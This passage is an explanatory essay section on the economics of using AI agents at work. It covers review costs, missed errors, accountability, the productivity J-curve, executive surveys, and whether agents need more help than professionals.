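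Most of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed made the task narrower instead. In 16 of the 20 cases, people had fixed the order of the steps in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. In the survey, 68% of agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. This is a form of scaffolding, but it makes agents more dependable by leaving fewer decisions to the model.

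### The cost of checking

Suppose a task takes a professional 7 hours and reviewing an agent's version takes 1 hour. If the reviewer accepts a share p of the agent's work and someone redoes the rest by hand, the average time per task in hours is

1 + 7(1 − p)

If the reviewer accepts half of the work, the average is 4.5 hours. The agent saves time once p, the share of work accepted, is above 1/7, or about 14%. In general, to save time, p has to exceed the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand.

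Patwardhan and colleagues used the same approach for GDPval and got less favourable numbers. The professionals took an average of 404 minutes per task, and reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes, so an agent saves time only if the reviewer accepts more than 27% of its work. The table gives average hours per task and leaves out the few minutes the agent needs.

| Share accepted | 7-hour task, 1-hour review | GDPval's average times |
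|---|---|---|
| No agent used | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 7.1 | 7.7 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 5.3 | 5.9 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 85% | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

GPT-5 produced its results 90 times faster than the professionals did. After adding time for reviewing its work and redoing what was rejected, Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that using it was only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper than working without AI. Using GPT-4o was slower than working without AI.

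GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate was about 85%. If reviewers accepted its work at that rate and still spent 109 minutes checking each task, the work would go about 2.4 times faster than by hand, and review would take up nearly two thirds of the total time. Even if the model's work were perfect, the same review time would limit the speedup to 3.7 times, so quicker review becomes more valuable as models improve.

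These estimates also depend on what counts as acceptable. The paper treats work as rejected whenever graders preferred the professional's version, but many employers would accept something slightly worse. The experts rated only about one in six of GPT-5's results unfit for use. If an employer redid only those, the average time would be about 3 hours, less than half the time the work takes without AI.

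The review time is uncertain too. GDPval's graders could compare the agent's work with a professional's version, but a reviewer at work normally has no such version, so review might take longer. A manager who already knows the bakery, though, might need much less than 109 minutes. The calculation also leaves out the time people spend reviewing each other's work, which makes the agent look worse than it should.

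Asking the agent to try again doesn't always help. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that repeating a request until GPT-5's work is acceptable would be 1.39 times faster than working by hand, but they assume that every attempt at a task has the same chance of success. They think the chance would rise as the professional improved the prompt. It could also fall, because a task the agent has already failed is more likely to be one it can't do.

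In the 7-hour example, suppose the agent always succeeds at half the tasks and always fails at the rest. Allowing a second attempt raises the average time from 4.5 hours to 5, because the reviewer spends another hour on every task the agent can't do. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance of success, a second attempt would lower the average to 3.25 hours.

### Errors that review misses

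Some errors will get past the reviewer. If this happens on a share m of all tasks, and each such error costs L hours of work to put right, the average time becomes

1 + 7(1 − p) + mL

When the reviewer accepts half of the work, the agent saves 2.5 hours per task. If one task in 100 contains a missed error that adds 250 hours of work, the saving disappears.

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out catastrophic mistakes. They estimate that GPT-5 saves about $55 on a task that costs $361 when a professional does it, and about one in 50 of its results was catastrophic. If reviewers missed a tenth of those, one task in 500 would end in disaster. The whole saving would be lost if those disasters cost more than about $27,500 each on average. A fair comparison would also subtract the losses from disasters that professionals cause.

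Employers can't safely assume that reviewers will catch nearly every error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that checking finished output doesn't reliably reveal agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. At the bank, an analyst might approve the cash flow figures before the agent uses them in a memo. There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), experiments on oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks, and researchers have only begun to study how people oversee agents at work.

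Employers could check less if they knew which results to doubt. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agents on 750 audits of patient records. One audit checks whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives a verdict and states how confident it is, and a rule determines whether the verdict is accepted or sent to a clinician.

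GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a reliability target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. A hospital with 1,000 cases would need 96 more reviews with GPT-5.4, even though it scored slightly higher. A target of 76% is low for medical work, and a higher one would require more review.

### Who answers for mistakes

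A bank can discipline or dismiss an analyst who submits a careless memo, but it can't hold an agent responsible in this way. Someone on the staff therefore has to answer for the agent's work, and that person has good reason to check it.

Staff may also be tempted not to check. MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026), based on a three-year study of more than 50 companies, warns that workers can use AI to produce impressive work that contains errors or that they don't understand. It recommends making workers accountable for what they submit, and suggests planting random errors to see whether they notice. It also stresses that users need enough expertise to judge the output. So a bank can't safely replace its analyst with a cheaper checker who doesn't understand lending.

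### Are organisations the bottleneck?

Some researchers think the main obstacle is how slowly organisations change. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson describes a "J-curve", in which measured productivity falls after a major new technology arrives and rises later. MIT Sloan explains that much of the early effort goes into new processes and skills, and official figures mostly miss these investments.

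Suppose 10 of a bank's 100 lending staff spend a year redesigning loan reviews for agents. The other 90 complete 10% fewer reviews than the full team did, so productivity seems to fall by 10%. If the new process then lets all 100 complete 20% more reviews than before the change, productivity seems to jump by a third in one year. Neither figure measures the technology well, because the fall doesn't count the redesigned process as something the staff produced, and the jump doesn't count the year that 10 of them spent on it.

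In February 2026, Brynjolfsson argued that productivity gains from AI had begun to arrive. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports his estimate that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. He said it would take several more periods of growth to confirm the trend. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in the national figures, and CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* also warns against reading them too optimistically. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm, which gives him a commercial interest in the subject.

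The J-curve is a plausible account of why capable models might have little measurable effect at first. But spending money on a technology that doesn't work would also lower productivity, so an early dip in productivity alone can't show that the models are good enough. Comparing companies that use the same model would be more informative. If those that redesigned their work did much better than the others, organisation was the constraint.

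Ethan Mollick puts more of the blame on caution. In *The IT department*, Mollick (2026) calls that department the place where AI goes to die. He argues that IT staff have to minimise risk, while companies need to experiment with AI and tolerate failures, according to the summary in Hvylya's *Wharton's Mollick names the corporate department where AI goes to die*. Microsoft, which sells business software, replies that permissions, access to data and records of agents' actions allow a company to use AI widely. Some caution also seems reasonable while nobody knows how many errors reviewers miss.

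The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect slow change even if models keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages: new capabilities, products built on them, early adoption, and adaptation by the wider world. In their newsletter of the same name, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models can't remove the obstacles in the later stages. For example, laws, professional codes and liability for malpractice discourage doctors from handing over their decisions to AI.

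They also distinguish having access to AI from using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. AI may also speed up a part of the work that wasn't causing the delay. If the credit committee meets only on Thursdays, finishing the bakery memo on Monday doesn't get the owner an earlier answer.

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute some of the difficulty to the agents themselves, not only to organisations. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they co-wrote a paper urging developers to measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind.

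### What companies say holds them back

Survey results depend on who is asked. Pan and colleagues found that 38% of developers ranked technical performance, which includes reliability, as their top challenge, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. But people who build agents are likely to notice technical problems most. The figures also cover only agents that had reached at least a trial, so they leave out projects that lawyers or IT departments stopped earlier.

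Baslandze and colleagues surveyed finance executives, who have less reason to focus on engineering. Among companies that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% said the technology was too immature, 36% said their workers lacked training, 36% had privacy concerns, and 33% were uncertain what AI could do. Only 18% mentioned expense and 11% a lack of data. These companies may have had little experience of the best agents, so their answers are better evidence of why they hadn't invested than of what agents could do.

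In a survey by the trade publisher PYMNTS (2026), by contrast, more than seven in ten executives said that constraints inside their companies limited AI's performance more than the technology did. Only 11% mainly blamed the technology's functionality or accuracy. The most common complaint was data quality, at 63%.

Part of this disagreement may come from people labelling the same failure differently. If an agent uses last year's accounts because the loan folder is a mess, an executive may call the mistake a data problem and a developer may call the agent unreliable. The two academic surveys deserve more weight, and doubts about the technology came first in both. Both surveys date from 2025, though, and today's agents are considerably more reliable.

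### Would a professional need this much help?

A worker who needs someone else to gather the context, spell out the request and check every result does not yet match a professional. In *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer*, the blogger ezyang describes how an experienced engineer who joins a company to lead a large project first reads code and documents, talks to colleagues, asks questions and takes on small tasks. The engineer also notices when a program needs something nobody asked for, such as automated tests before its public release.

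This is a strong objection, but it should count only the help that a professional wouldn't need. A new analyst also needs a login, permission to see customer files and a copy of the bank's template, and a manager will review the analyst's first memos. Needing this help doesn't show that the agent is worse. But a good analyst finds out why the committee rejected the other chain, while someone may have to plan for the agent not asking. The analyst also needs less supervision each month, whereas the agent may repeat a mistake until someone changes its instructions.

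Some of this passivity may come from how companies design and use agents. ezyang points out that people expect an assistant to follow instructions and would be surprised if a coding agent began asking about the company's priorities. So even an agent that could gather context like a senior engineer might never get the chance.

The agent could also be worth using without matching the analyst. Once someone has written the bank's lending habits into a skill, every copy of the agent can use it, while each new analyst has to learn those habits. If writing the skill and checking the agent's work take less time than the agent saves, the bank gains even though it still depends on people who know how to judge a loan.
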